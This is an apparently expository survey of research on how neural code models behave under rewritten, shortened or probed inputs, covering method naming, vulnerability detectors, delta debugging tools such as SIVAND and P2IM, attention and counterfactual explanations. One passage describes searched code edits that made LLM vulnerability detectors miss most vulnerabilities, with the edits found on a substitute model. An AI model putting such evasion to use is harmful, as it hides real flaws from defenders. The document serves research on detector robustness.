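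A model that names every method `run` gives the same answer however a program is rewritten, and so does a detector that flags every function. Stability is therefore useful only if the answer also changes when the program's behaviour does. In *An Empirical Study on Capability of Large Language Models*, Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2024) tested for both stability and sensitivity to changes in behaviour, using a framework called EMPICA.

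They had four language models write Java and Python solutions to 164 programming problems, and then tested each model on its own code, so that unfamiliar code would not put it at a disadvantage. Four rewrites kept the meaning, such as renaming variables or swapping the branches of an `if` statement along with its condition. Four others changed it, for example by reversing a condition without swapping the branches, or by replacing `+` with `%`. The table shows how often each model then suggested a different method name:

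| Model | Java: same meaning | Java: changed meaning | Python: same meaning | Python: changed meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code Llama | 41% | 50% | 56% | 58% |
| GPT-3.5 | 47% | 62% | 60% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 35% | 54% | 47% | 65% |
| MagicCoder | 29% | 52% | 44% | 56% |

A model that followed the code's behaviour would have low numbers in the "same meaning" columns and high ones in the others. MagicCoder came closest in Java, with a gap of 23 points. In Python, GPT-3.5 changed its predicted name slightly more often when the behaviour stayed the same than when it changed. Renaming variables disrupted predictions more than any other rewrite that preserved meaning. DeepSeek-Coder kept the same name for only about a third of the methods after their variables were renamed.

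Summaries were much more stable, but they should have changed when the code's meaning did. On a scale where 1 means identical, summaries of the original and rewritten code had a similarity of about 0.9, whether or not the rewrite had changed the meaning. For example, Code Llama wrote a function that checks whether a number is prime. After Nguyen and colleagues reversed its conditions, the function returned `false` for every number from 2 upwards, yet Code Llama still described it as a test for primes.

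The check on changed meaning has two weaknesses. A function can keep its purpose despite a bug, so a programmer may rightly still call a broken prime test `isPrime`. The similarity score is also crude, since two sentences that differ only in a "not" can score as nearly identical. But the summary of the prime test went beyond the function's purpose and described conditions that were no longer in the code.

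The four models are now old. Nguyen and colleagues found that size made little difference among three versions of DeepSeek-Coder, the largest of which has 33 billion parameters, but this is weak evidence about much newer models.

### Vulnerability detectors

There is less reason for a vulnerability detector's answer to change when variables are renamed, because an unchecked copy can overflow a buffer whatever its variables are called. Names can still be weak evidence when the detector is given only one function. For example, a parameter called `checked_len` suggests that the caller has already checked its value, but the programmer may be wrong, and an attacker can choose any name.

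Risse and Böhme (2023), in *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*, tested six pre-trained detectors, including CodeBERT, UniXcoder and VulBERTa, with 11 rewrites. On Devign, rewriting the test functions lowered accuracy by an average of 2.5 points, from 65.7%. Always answering "safe" would be correct for about 54% of these functions, so the rewrites removed about a fifth of the detectors' advantage over that baseline.

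Renaming the function or its parameters cost only about one point or less. The most damaging rewrites were:

- changing the order of the parameters, which cost 2.3 to 10.6 points;
- adding a function that does nothing and calling it, 1.8 to 18.1 points;
- pasting code from the training set into a comment, 2.1 to 11.5 points.

Reordering a function's parameters preserves a program's meaning only if every caller changes its arguments to match, but changes to the callers can't affect the output of a detector that isn't given them as input.

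The usual remedy is to add rewritten functions to the training data. When Risse and Böhme applied the same rewrite to the training and test functions, the average loss shrank from 2.5 points to 0.7. When they trained on one rewrite and tested on another, the loss grew to 3.2 points, more than with no rewritten training data. Learning to ignore extra comments, for example, doesn't teach a detector to ignore an extra function. Training on a random mix of the other rewrites recovered part of the loss. Tests that use the same rewrite in training and testing therefore exaggerate how much the training helps.

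Risse and Böhme then tested whether the detectors responded correctly to a change in meaning. Their dataset, VulnPatchPairs, pairs every vulnerable function in Devign with its fixed version, for 26,200 functions in all. Detectors trained on Devign classified only 43.4% of these functions correctly on average, and the best classified 52.7% correctly, while random guessing would get 50%. Although renaming barely affected these detectors, on average they flagged the fixed versions as vulnerable more often than the flawed ones.

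Wrong labels explain some of this. Risse and Böhme checked by hand 100 functions that were labelled vulnerable. Of these, 23 had no vulnerability and another nine were undecided. But random label errors should pull accuracy towards 50%, not below it. Training on the pairs raised accuracy on pairs to 59.8%, but those detectors scored 55.9% on ordinary Devign functions, almost ten points below detectors trained on Devign.

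### Language models and disguised flaws

General language models can explain their verdicts, so a researcher can test whether the explanation still holds after the program is rewritten. In *Beyond True or False*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took 100 small programs from the Juliet Test Suite and removed comments and names that gave away the answer. They then applied a selection from 26 rewrites to each program, leaving the lines that cause the flaw unchanged. Every rewritten program had to compile, and two people checked that its meaning was the same.

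A model got credit for finding a flaw only if it also identified the cause, as judged by GPT-5. The table shows the resulting F1, multiplied by 100, for five of the ten models. In the last two columns, the prompt also named the type of flaw to look for:

| Model | Original | Rewritten | Original, type given | Rewritten, type given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 89.1 | 72.1 | 88.7 | 65.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75.0 | 57.8 | 86.7 | 71.1 |
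| Grok-4 | 69.2 | 23.6 | 92.8 | 72.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.1 | 22.9 | 96.0 | 80.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 40.0 | 24.1 | 51.5 | 57.8 |

The ten models' scores dropped by an average of 26.7 points, or 14.5 when the prompt gave the type of flaw. Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recovered most of their loss when given the type, which suggests that the extra code had mainly distracted them from the flaw. Claude Sonnet 4 improved on the rewritten programs when given the type, and its answers showed that it had recognized the attempt to hide the flaw.

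The test set is small, and Juliet programs are much simpler than real code. Lu and colleagues chose rewrites that make the code look as different as possible, so a programmer's ordinary edits would probably do less harm. All ten models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results may not hold for current ones.

*SoK* (2025) reports that robustness to rewriting varied widely among six language models and a fine-tuned UniXcoder used as vulnerability detectors, and was unrelated to their accuracy on unmodified code. Rewriting can also change how readily a detector flags code as vulnerable. *LLMxCPG* (2025), which presents a detector that reads selected slices of a program, found that rewrites lowered the detector's precision on PrimeVul and raised its recall, so recall alone would have suggested an improvement.

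Edits found by search also make detectors miss vulnerabilities far more often than random edits do. In *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors* (2026), searched edits made every model tested except GPT-5-mini miss more than 87% of the vulnerabilities it had correctly detected before. CodeAstra's correct detections fell from 3,454 to four. Some of the edits that renamed variables stopped the code from compiling, but most did not. The internals of GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini are not public, so the attackers searched for edits on a substitute model and then used them on these two.

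## Removing tokens to find what a prediction depends on

Researchers can also delete parts of a program, even if that changes its meaning, and check whether the model still makes the same prediction. If code2vec predicts `sort` from half of a sorting method, it didn't need the other half. A method with 76 tokens has 2⁷⁶ possible subsets, too many to test, so researchers borrowed a faster search from software testing.

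### Delta debugging step by step

Zeller and Hildebrandt first used delta debugging to shorten bug reports for the Mozilla browser. If a long web page crashes the browser, a developer wants the shortest piece of the page that still crashes it. For a neural code model, the test "does it still crash?" becomes "does the model still make the same prediction?" The search goes as follows:

1. Split the input into two parts.
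2. Run the model on each part alone. If a part gets the original prediction, discard the rest and start again with that part.
3. Otherwise, remove one part at a time and run the model on the remainder. If a remainder gets the original prediction, keep it and continue from step 2 with parts of the same size.
4. If nothing worked, split the input into twice as many parts and return to step 2.
5. Stop when every part is a single token and no deletion preserves the prediction.

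The result is a 1-minimal input, which means that removing any one of the remaining tokens changes the prediction.

Take the C statement `*dst++ = *src++;`, which copies one character and moves both pointers forward. It has eight tokens. Now imagine a crude vulnerability detector that flags any code containing both `dst` and `src`:

| Tokens left | Parts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `* dst ++ = * src ++ ;` | 2 | Neither half has both names, so split further |
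| `* dst ++ = * src ++ ;` | 4 | The detector still flags the code without `++ =` |
| `* dst * src ++ ;` | 3 | It still flags the code without `++ ;` |
| `* dst * src` | 2 | Neither half has both names, so split further |
| `* dst * src` | 4 | It still flags the code without the first `*` |
| `dst * src` | 3 | It still flags the code without `*` |
| `dst src` | 2 | Neither name is enough alone, so stop |

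The search runs the detector 28 times, whereas trying every subset would take about 250 runs. In the worst case, the number of runs grows with the square of the input's length. The search uses only the model's predictions, so it also works on models whose internals are secret.

The remaining tokens, `dst src`, are not valid C. Models that take plain token sequences can still process them, but code2vec needs a syntax tree, so a tool that tests code2vec has to skip versions that don't parse.

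### SIVAND and the shrinking Android method

Rabin and colleagues built this search into a tool called SIVAND in 2021. In their main example, code2vec has to name an Android method:

```java
@Override
public void onCreate(Bundle savedInstanceState) {
    super.onCreate(savedInstanceState);
    setContentView(R.layout.fragmentdetails);
}
```

A programmer would have several clues. The call to `super.onCreate` suggests that the method replaces one of the same name in its parent class, and `setContentView` is what Android programs call to fill a screen. SIVAND deleted single characters here, and code2vec's prediction remained `onCreate` throughout:

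| Step | Version | Probability of `onCreate` |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The original method | 1.0 |
| 7 | `void onCreate(Bundle savceState) { super.onCreate(snceState); setContentView(s); }` | 1.0 |
| 10 | `void onCreate(Bu savate) { s.onCreate(snceState); setContentView(s); }` | 0.99 |
| 18 | `id onCreate(Bu save) { s.onCreate(snte);; }` | 0.46 |
| 27 | `d onCreate(u ve){s.onCreate(e); }` | 0.86 |
| 29 | `d onCreate(u ve){s.onCreate();}` | 0.79 |

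The reduced method contains no sign of Android and no `super`. Its body has only the call to another `onCreate`, and code2vec copies that name. The probability dips to 0.46 and then recovers as the code gets shorter, so leftover fragments can lower a model's confidence.

Rabin and colleagues ran SIVAND on 1,000 methods that both naming models had named correctly and on 2,000 Python functions, half of them with a misused variable, that both variable-misuse models had judged correctly. This time SIVAND deleted whole tokens:

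| Model | Task | Average length in tokens | Share of removable tokens deleted | Versions tried per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| code2vec | Method naming | 76 | 62.4% | 351 |
| code2seq | Method naming | 76 | 61.2% | 355 |
| Recurrent network | Variable misuse | 82 | 93.6% | 237 |
| Transformer | Variable misuse | 82 | 89.4% | 241 |

The percentages for variable misuse are high partly because they exclude variables, which SIVAND had to keep since any of them could be the bug or its repair. The two models therefore needed little besides the variables and their order. The reduced programs had two to five times fewer tokens in total.

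SIVAND could delete more tokens for the recurrent network than for the Transformer because the recurrent network depends mostly on neighbouring tokens, which is not a strength. In one function, `mtime` had replaced the programmer's `name` in a call to `_path`. The tokens left for the recurrent network centred on that call, where `mtime` looked out of place next to `name`. Those left for the Transformer centred on a later line that assigned a value to `mtime`, which is odd for a variable already in use. A programmer could give either reason for suspecting a bug.

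A developer can't use SIVAND to decide whether to trust a prediction, because across all the models it deleted a similar share of the tokens when the prediction was right (62.9%) and when it was wrong (64.8%).

### Keeping the shortened program grammatical

Only about one in ten of the reduced programs that SIVAND tried for method naming were valid Java. In *Syntax-Guided Program Reduction for Understanding Neural Code Intelligence Models*, Rabin, Hussain and Alipour (2022) replaced plain delta debugging with Perses, a program reducer. Perses deletes whole branches of the syntax tree, and only where the language's grammar allows, so every program it tries is valid. On 350 Java methods, it removed 20% more tokens than SIVAND on average, in 70% fewer steps and half the time.

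Hierarchical delta debugging speeds up the search by working through the syntax tree level by level, and ProbDD does so by estimating which deletions are most likely to succeed. *AutoDiDact* (2026) doesn't need a grammar because it infers the structure of an input from the input itself and the test it has to pass.

The choice of reducer affects the explanation. code2vec correctly named one method `main`. A reducer that could remove only whole branches of the syntax tree left an empty method with a parameter called `args`. One that could remove single characters left code that included a call to `Main`. Either clue was enough for code2vec to predict `main`, so a developer who saw only one of the reduced programs would miss the other clue.

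To find patterns across many methods, Rabin and colleagues looked for key tokens, which appear in at least half of the shortened programs with the same name. The key tokens for `equals` included sensible clues such as `boolean`, `Object` and `obj`. For code2seq's predictions, the only key token for `init` was `void`, and `get` had none. Many Java methods return `void`, so it can't be what distinguishes `init` from other names. The shortened programs for these two names had too little in common to explain what the model had learned.

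### Does the flaw survive the shortening?

With vulnerability detection, one can also check whether the shortened function still contains the flaw. Suneja, Zheng and colleagues did so in *Probing Model Signal-Awareness via Prediction-Preserving Input Minimization*, published at about the same time as SIVAND. Their method, P2IM, shortens each vulnerable function that a detector has flagged, trying only versions that compile and rejecting any in which the deletions have created a new flaw. A separate checker, usually the static analyser Infer, then looks for the original flaw in the 1-minimal version.

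One function from the Juliet suite copies 11 characters into a buffer with room for 10. A convolutional network with an F1 of 97 correctly flagged it as vulnerable. P2IM then deleted the copying line, `data[i] = source[i];`, leaving an empty loop. The network still flagged the function, although the buffer could no longer overflow.

Suneja and colleagues turned this check into a stricter form of recall, signal-aware recall:

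signal-aware recall = flawed functions flagged whose 1-minimal version still has the flaw / all flawed functions

Suppose a test set has 100 flawed functions and a detector flags 95 of them. If 60 of the 95 still have the flaw after shortening, recall is 95% and signal-aware recall is 60%. The two scores would be equal if the detector always relied on the flaw.

They tested three kinds of network on s-bAbI, Juliet and 6,728 functions from GitHub projects. Each cell shows recall, then signal-aware recall, in percent:

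| Network | s-bAbI | Juliet | GitHub code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 95.4 → 58.4 | 99.9 → 77.0 | 54.9 → 46.2 |
| Recurrent | 95.9 → 59.6 | 98.6 → 76.0 | 61.8 → 52.4 |
| Graph | 99.7 → 62.7 | 99.9 → 76.8 | 69.8 → 60.8 |

The graph network has almost perfect recall on s-bAbI, but it would have flagged more than a third of the flawed functions even without the flaw. On the script-written data, the functions flagged by the three networks overlapped by 95% on s-bAbI and 97% on Juliet. Because the networks work in very different ways, Suneja and colleagues suspect that all three picked up the same quirks of the datasets.

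The smaller drop on GitHub code is not a sign of better learning, since the networks' accuracy there was only 57% to 60%. The GitHub functions also come from D2A, which bases its labels on Infer's alerts. Because Infer was the main checker too, signal-aware recall on that data partly measures agreement with Infer.

### Limits of the checker and of the search

Signal-aware recall is only as reliable as the checker. When Infer disagreed with the original label, P2IM fell back on matching the line numbers of the flaw, which is more lenient. Suneja and colleagues remark that a perfect checker would make neural detectors unnecessary.

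Requiring every version to compile also favours the detector. On Juliet, P2IM could not shorten 14% of the functions that the convolutional network had correctly flagged, mostly because they needed Windows files and the experiments ran on Linux. These functions kept their flaws, so they couldn't count against the network.

A 1-minimal input may not be the shortest one. Suppose a detector flags code that contains `strcpy`, a risky copying function, and also flags code that contains both `dst` and `src`. The search may stop at `dst src`, although `strcpy` alone would be shorter. Suneja and colleagues give the detector credit whenever the final version has the flaw, even if a shorter version without it would get the same prediction. They therefore describe their score as an upper limit on how often the detector uses the flaw.

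The search can also underrate a detector. If the flaw and an irrelevant pattern are each enough to trigger an alarm, the search may delete the flaw and keep the pattern, and the detector then gets no credit for being able to recognize the flaw. A low score therefore shows that the detector didn't need the flaw to raise an alarm, but doesn't show that it ignored the flaw.

Delta debugging also works best when adding code to a fragment that already produces the prediction never changes that prediction. Neural networks don't guarantee this. *WheaCha* (Wang, Wang and Wang, 2021) describes a graph network that predicts `addItem` for one method and also for the fragment `mItems.add()` alone. Delta debugging stopped at a longer fragment that also contained `size`, `return` and `position`, because deleting any one of these three changed the prediction. Deleting all three together would have kept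 the prediction as `addItem`, but the search did not test that deletion.

### Distractor tokens

Deleting a token can change a model's confidence without changing its prediction, as in the `onCreate` example. In 2023, Rabin, Suneja and colleagues studied these changes on all four tasks. They call a token a distractor if removing it leaves the prediction the same but raises or lowers the model's probability for that prediction by at least 0.1.

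In one case, code2seq's probability for a method name fell from 0.86 to 0.75 when `throw` and `new` disappeared. In another, it rose from 0.32 to 0.44 after the search deleted the variable name `otherCast` and a dot. The team ran delta debugging on 1,000 inputs per task and recorded the shifts along the way:

| Task | Model | Inputs with a rise of 0.1 or more | Inputs with a fall of 0.1 or more | Inputs with either |
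|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability detection | Recurrent network | 42.1% | 43.5% | 46.1% |
| Vulnerability detection | Convolutional network | 32.2% | 54.0% | 54.7% |
| Method naming | code2vec | 46.2% | 64.1% | 65.2% |
| Method naming | code2seq | 44.9% | 72.7% | 74.8% |
| Variable misuse | Recurrent network | 85.0% | 93.5% | 94.4% |
| Variable misuse | Transformer | 79.8% | 95.3% | 95.6% |
| Code search (yes or no) | CodeBERT | 28.5% | 34.4% | 46.9% |

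Such shifts are clearly common, but comparisons between the rows are less reliable. The variable-misuse models seem the most affected, with shifts on 95.6% of inputs for the Transformer. However, the search could not delete variables on that task, only the code around them, and Rabin and colleagues give this as a reason for the high figures. An input also counts if a single step moves the probability by 0.1, so more successful steps give it more chances to count. If each of 30 steps had an independent 10% chance of moving the probability that much, 96% of inputs would count.

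The number of possible answers also affects how far a removal step can move the probability without changing the prediction. On a yes-or-no question, the predicted answer must keep a probability of at least 0.5, so the probability can move by at most 0.5. A naming model chooses among thousands of names, so a name with a probability of 0.2 can still be the top prediction. This may partly explain why the largest average shift was 0.74 for code2vec and only 0.47 for CodeBERT. Rabin and colleagues interpret the difference as a sign that code2vec is more susceptible to distractors.

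Their interpretation of CodeBERT is harder to defend. Because it had the smallest maximum shifts in confidence, they conclude that it may rely more on individual tokens than the other models do. If it did, deleting one of those tokens should change its confidence a lot. Small shifts fit better with a model that relies on many tokens together, or with one that is overconfident whatever the input.

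The team also listed the tokens that the search most often deleted in steps with a large shift. They fall into similar groups on every task: control flow (`if`, `return`), operators (`=`, `<`), numbers, data types and punctuation. `if`, `return` and `=` appear in the lists for all four tasks, but they are also among the most common tokens in any program, and the lists don't correct for that. Delta debugging also removes tokens in chunks, so a semicolon can get onto the list because the search removed it along with an important name.

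### Is shortened code a fair test?

The main objection to all these studies is that shortened code is unlike anything the model saw in training. No one would write a method like `d onCreate(u ve){s.onCreate();}`. The model's behaviour on such input may be a poor guide to how it handles ordinary programs.

Feng, Wallace and colleagues had already raised the problem for ordinary language in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (2018), where they shortened questions about a passage of text. One model correctly answered "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" and gave the same answer when the question was just "did", with its confidence rising from 0.78 to 0.91. People could no longer answer most of the shortened questions. The researchers attribute this to overconfidence, since training doesn't teach a model to be unsure about nonsense. When they trained the model to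 be unsure about shortened questions, the questions averaged 5.0 words when the search stopped, up from 2.3, and accuracy on normal questions stayed about the same. How far an input can be shortened therefore depends partly on how the model treats nonsense.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, add that a network's output on unfamiliar inputs depends partly on chance factors, such as the random numbers its training started from. An explanation based on such outputs may reflect those factors. They propose including shortened inputs in the training data, which lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points on average over six datasets.

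Researchers who shorten code have responded in several ways to the concern that the result is unlike ordinary code. Suneja and colleagues kept to code that compiles because they thought it unfair to test a detector on random fragments. The Perses version of SIVAND tries only grammatical programs. Both choices help, but an empty method is grammatical and still unusual. SIVAND's developers see the unusual code as part of the result. They argue that a model that took account of the whole function should lose confidence as more of it is removed, and these models mostly didn't. They don't conclude that the models learned nothing, because patterns such as "a variable used before its assignment" are real signs of a bug.

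Wang and colleagues tested the objection. They generated shortened programs and had 458 students and 84 professional developers check whether each one still matched its label. Then they added the programs to the training data, retrained four models, and compared SIVAND's explanations before and after retraining. Only 38% to 46% of the explanations stayed the same, and 21% to 35% changed completely. With their own method, 92% to 97% of the explanations stayed the same.

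They also object that SIVAND finds code that is enough for a prediction, whether or not the model needs it. In one method, the line `log("Add item;");` was enough for the graph network to predict `addItem`, but deleting it from the full method hardly changed the network's probabilities because `mItems.add()` was still there. Their method therefore looks for code that produces the same prediction on its own and changes the prediction when removed from the full method.

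The retraining experiment may favour Wang and colleagues' method, because the added programs came from the same procedure they use to find explanations. When people rejected a shortened program's label, the program got a new one, so retraining taught the models to change their answers on the kind of remainder that SIVAND tends to produce. Some of SIVAND's explanations had to change for that reason alone. Even so, the result is a good reason not to treat any single remainder as the explanation of a prediction.

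The broader finding is better supported. Under the stricter definition, Wang and colleagues never needed more than 15 tokens to explain a prediction by any of the four models. In 49% to 78% of cases, the explanation consisted only of separate names.

Tests on complete programs support the same conclusion. When Rabin and colleagues renamed one variable at a time in methods that code2seq had named correctly, the prediction changed in 14% of cases. When they renamed only variables on their list of key tokens, it changed in 38%. For code2vec, the figures were 11% and 18%. The renamed programs were still whole and readable, so the objection about unfamiliar input is much weaker here.

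### Shortening prompts for language models

The objection matters more for general language models that answer from a prompt. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) reports that erasing important words often produced inputs that were out of distribution for an instruction-tuned Gemma model, while models fine-tuned for one task were less affected.

Delta debugging has nevertheless found new uses with language models, mostly to save space. *SkillReducer* (2026) shortens the descriptions an AI agent reads to decide which skills, or sets of instructions, to load. It deletes clauses as long as the agent still picks the right skill. *Input Reduction Enhanced LLM-based Program Repair* (2025) uses the method for its original purpose, shortening the input that makes a program fail before a language model tries to repair the program.

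*How Much Prompt Is Enough?* by Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026) is the paper closest to SIVAND, which Alipour helped develop. They studied a prompt that shows a language model how to turn a request for a Python function into a list of logical conditions. They shortened the prompt's 1,749-character worked example for six models with 8 to 72 billion parameters, and kept a deletion only if the model's output still matched its original output on two test cases, twice in a row.

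On average, 65.3% of the characters could be deleted, ranging from 38.4% for Mistral-Small-24B to 87.3% for Llama-3.3-70B. The labels and conditions in the example remained more often than the notes explaining how one request related to the next. Larger models generally allowed more deletions, but model family also mattered. Gemma with 9 billion parameters allowed many more than Llama with 8 billion.

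The shortened examples also worked differently from model to model. With randomness turned off, 22 of 30 transfers to another model gave usable output, with an average accuracy of 78.1%. Llama-3.3-70B's example, cut to about 29 tokens, averaged about 49% on other models, and Qwen-2.5-32b's worked on none of them. A very short remainder thus seems to be specific to one model. Wang and colleagues similarly found that SIVAND's remainders changed when a model was retrained.

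The study used one prompt and only two test cases, and it used the same two cases to choose which deletions to keep and to measure the accuracy of the result. A shortened example could fail on a third case, so a developer who wants a shorter prompt would need to check it on requests not used in the search.

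## Attention, probes and explanations from inside the model

Deleting tokens shows which ones can be removed without changing a model's prediction, and it requires only the model's outputs. Researchers with access to the network can also examine its intermediate values, and a language model can write out reasons for its prediction. Each method produces what looks like an explanation, but it is hard to tell whether that explanation describes what happened inside the network.

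### Attention weights

Attention is the easiest explanation to obtain, because the network already computes the weights. It assigns a weight to each token in a program or, in code2vec, to each path through the syntax tree. The parts with the largest weights did not necessarily decide the prediction.

Rabin and colleagues compared that reading with SIVAND's results. When SIVAND had cut a program down to k tokens, they took the k tokens with the most attention in the original program and counted how many appeared in both sets:

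| Model | Task | Average overlap | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| code2vec | Method naming | 64% | 21% | 93% |
| code2seq | Method naming | 73% | 37% | 95% |
| Transformer | Variable misuse | 86% | 42% | 100% |

The SIVAND paper says early on that code2vec's attention matches the essential tokens "only poorly", but later counts its 60% to 80% overlap as large. The shortened programs kept between a fifth and a half of the original tokens, so k tokens drawn at random would overlap by roughly 20% to 50%. By that standard code2vec's attention is informative, but it still misses about a third of the tokens that SIVAND kept. The Transformer's 86% overlap is probably inflated, because SIVAND had to keep every variable on that task, and a model that has to point at variables is likely to give them large weights.

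Researchers also disagree about whether attention explains a model's predictions, as Paltenghi, Pandita and colleagues (2022) recount in *Follow-up Attention*. Early work on recurrent networks found that one could often substitute quite different attention weights without changing the prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that such substitutes work for one input at a time, and that a model is very unlikely to have misleading weights on all its inputs.

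Each layer of a transformer has several attention heads, and each head has its own weights. A network with 24 layers and 16 heads per layer produces 384 sets of weights for a single input. Two researchers who combine them differently can get different explanations of the same prediction.

### Comparing attention with programmers

Paltenghi and Pradel (2021) compared attention with the way people read code in *Thinking Like a Developer*. They showed 91 people the bodies of Java methods and asked them to name the methods. The code was blurred, and moving the mouse over a token made it readable. This produced 1,508 records of where people looked. They measured the rank correlation between these records and the attention of two networks, one of them the 2016 convolutional network that can copy words from the body.

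Both networks have two kinds of attention. Copy attention picks a word from the body to put into the name, and regular attention weighs the tokens when the network composes a word itself. Pradel (2023) gives these correlations in a talk on the study:

| Network | Attention | All methods | Methods named with an F1 of at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | Regular | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| Convolutional | Copy | 0.49 | 0.55 |
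| Transformer | Regular | −0.20 | 0.02 |
| Transformer | Copy | 0.47 | 0.55 |

Copy attention resembled human reading fairly well, but regular attention hardly resembled it. One difference was that people focused on text in quotation marks, while the networks mostly gave it little weight. The match was closer on methods that the networks named well.

Attention that more closely matches that of developers doesn't guarantee good results. *Where to Look When Repairing Code* (2023) also compared the attention of models and developers, this time in bug fixing. Two repair networks, SequenceR and Recoder, had correlations of 0.35 and 0.44 with developers, compared with 0.56 between one developer and another. According to Pradel's talk, developers produced a plausible fix in 68 of 98 attempts, while only 2 of each network's 80 highest-ranked fixes were plausible.

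Blurring code may change how people read it, so Paltenghi and colleagues used an eye tracker instead. In 92 sessions, 25 developers answered questions such as what would happen if a program that classifies triangles left out a call to `order()`. Of three language models given the same questions, the 16-billion-parameter CodeGen had the attention closest to the developers', but the correlation was only 0.23.

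Su and McMillan (2026), in *Predicting Human Visual Attention on Words in Source Code*, fine-tuned a language model of about 350 million parameters to predict where programmers look, for instance to help design programming tools. They added a training penalty whenever the model's attention to a word differed from the share of time programmers spent looking at that word. Because training can produce this resemblance directly, human-like attention is weak evidence of human-like reasoning.

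### The few tokens that decide a prediction

Wang and colleagues objected that SIVAND may keep code a model doesn't need. They call the tokens that decide a prediction the wheat and the rest of the program the chaff. The wheat must be both sufficient and necessary for the prediction, and no shorter set of tokens can meet both conditions.

The tool searches in two stages. It first tries every single statement, then every pair, then every group of three, and across a million programs it never needed a larger group. In the `addItem` example this leaves `mItems.add(position, genItem());`. The tool then deletes pieces of that statement until only `mItems.add()` remains. If it can't delete a name, it tries replacing it with a word the model has never seen. This shows whether the prediction depends on the name `bar` in `foo.bar` or only on the code accessing some field of `foo`.

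The results often reflect poorly on the models. For a complete sorting method, the wheat (the features that determine the prediction) was the variable name `swapped`. Wang and colleagues classified wheat as semantic if the prediction depended on data-flow edges or similar links. For the graph network on variable misuse, the wheat was semantic in only 0.49% of the programs.

The two experiments measure different things, which may explain why that figure seems to contradict Allamanis and colleagues, whose graph network became far less accurate without its data-flow edges. Allamanis and colleagues retrained the network without the edges and tested it on whole files, whereas the wheat averages seven tokens on this task, too few to contain much data flow. A method that looks for the shortest fragment may therefore understate how much a model uses connections across a program.

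Wang and colleagues also used the wheat to grade other explanation methods. Integrated Gradients adds up how strongly the output responds to each feature as the input goes from blank to its actual value. SHAP estimates each feature's average contribution across many combinations of features. The table shows how often the highest-ranked features included all of the wheat:

| Model | Attention: top 10% | Attention: top 90% | Integrated Gradients: top 10% | Integrated Gradients: top 90% | SHAP: top 10% | SHAP: top 90% |
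|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| code2vec | 52.5% | 69.2% | 8.2% | 27.9% | 4.4% | 55.2% |
| seq-GNN | 41.4% | 60.1% | 1.7% | 25.5% | 6.1% | 60.6% |
| Graph network | 38.2% | 61.2% | 2.0% | 23.2% | 4.7% | 65.2% |
| CodeBERT | 42.0% | 63.1% | 6.2% | 29.5% | 6.2% | 73.6% |

Attention did far better than the other two methods at the top of the ranking. If the wheat has seven tokens, a random 90% of the program would contain all seven about 48% of the time (0.9⁷), so Integrated Gradients did worse than chance at that cutoff. The comparison assumes that the wheat is the right answer, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the other methods define importance differently.

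They also showed 32 data scientists explanations, each consisting of the training methods whose wheat was most similar to that of the method in question. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the accuracy of the explanations 4.5 but their comfort with using the model only 3.1. Some said in interviews that an accurate explanation doesn't help much when it shows that the model uses almost random features of the text. Their response seems reasonable, given that the model recognizes sorting by the word `swapped`.

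### Counterfactual explanations

Programmers who get a warning usually want to know what to change, and a counterfactual explanation shows them a small edit that would change the model's prediction. *Counterfactual Explanations for Models of Code* (Cito, Murali and colleagues, 2021) describes a tool that produces these explanations, built at Facebook, where three models reviewed proposed code changes. The models predicted whether a change would slow the software down, whether its test plan needed a screenshot, and whether it might spread untrusted data. The last task is close to vulnerability detection, but none of the three is one of the four standard tests.

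The tool hides a token and uses a pre-trained network, of the same kind as CodeBERT, to fill the gap with a plausible replacement. If the tested model's prediction changes, the edit serves as an explanation. If no single replacement changes it, the tool adds another token to the most promising candidate and tries again. It changes every occurrence of a name together, because engineers found partial renaming useless.

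In one example, a change replaced the call `genStoreHandle` with `genHandle`, and the model predicted a slowdown. The explanation was that the model would not have predicted a slowdown if the new call had been `genSimple`. The developer then knows to check that call rather than the other edited lines.

Counterfactuals resemble the attacks on code2vec that search for a harmful variable name, since both make a small edit that flips the prediction. An attack leaves the right answer unchanged, so the flip is an error, whereas a counterfactual edit should change the right answer too. The tool can't check this because it has no access to the right answer. Cito and colleagues argue that if a model is accurate on ordinary code, its prediction will usually change when the right answer does. An edit that makes no sense as a reason for the prediction suggests that the prediction was wrong.

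Three engineers and researchers at Facebook tried the explanations on 30 predictions. They found the explanations useful in 25 cases and correctly judged in 26 whether the model's prediction was right. They trusted a prediction when the explanation pointed to code they already suspected, though one of them warned that this could be confirmation bias. They disliked edits that called nonexistent methods, and explanations with too many edits.

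The study was small and had no comparison group that judged the same predictions without explanations. The tool also often finds either no short counterfactual or too many. Cito and colleagues separately sampled 30 changes for which experts had written down their reasons, and the tool found a counterfactual with at most five edited tokens for only 11 of them. For 10 of those 11, at least one of the top five explanations matched the experts' reasons. But the number of counterfactuals per change ranged from 1 to 124, and each is a different account of what the prediction depended on.

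### Probes: what the activations contain

When a network processes code, each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, called its activations. A probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as input and predicts some property of the code. The usual choice is a linear probe:

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts only w and b, not the network. If the probe does well on new code, the activations contain information about the property in an easily readable form.

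Troshin and Chirkova (2022), in *Probing Pretrained Models of Source Codes*, probed several pre-trained models for eight properties. For variable misuse, they randomly swapped variables in Java functions, added an intact copy of each, and gave the probe the activations of one variable. The table shows error rates for CodeT5 with 220 million parameters on six of the eight:

| What the probe predicts | Error |
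|---|---|
| Whether a variable is declared at the point where the code uses it | 1.4% |
| Whether a variable is the wrong one | 4.6% |
| Whether data flows between two tokens, and how | 16.1% |
| A hidden variable name, from 15 common ones | 16.2% |
| Whether a solution to a contest problem is correct | 22.8% |
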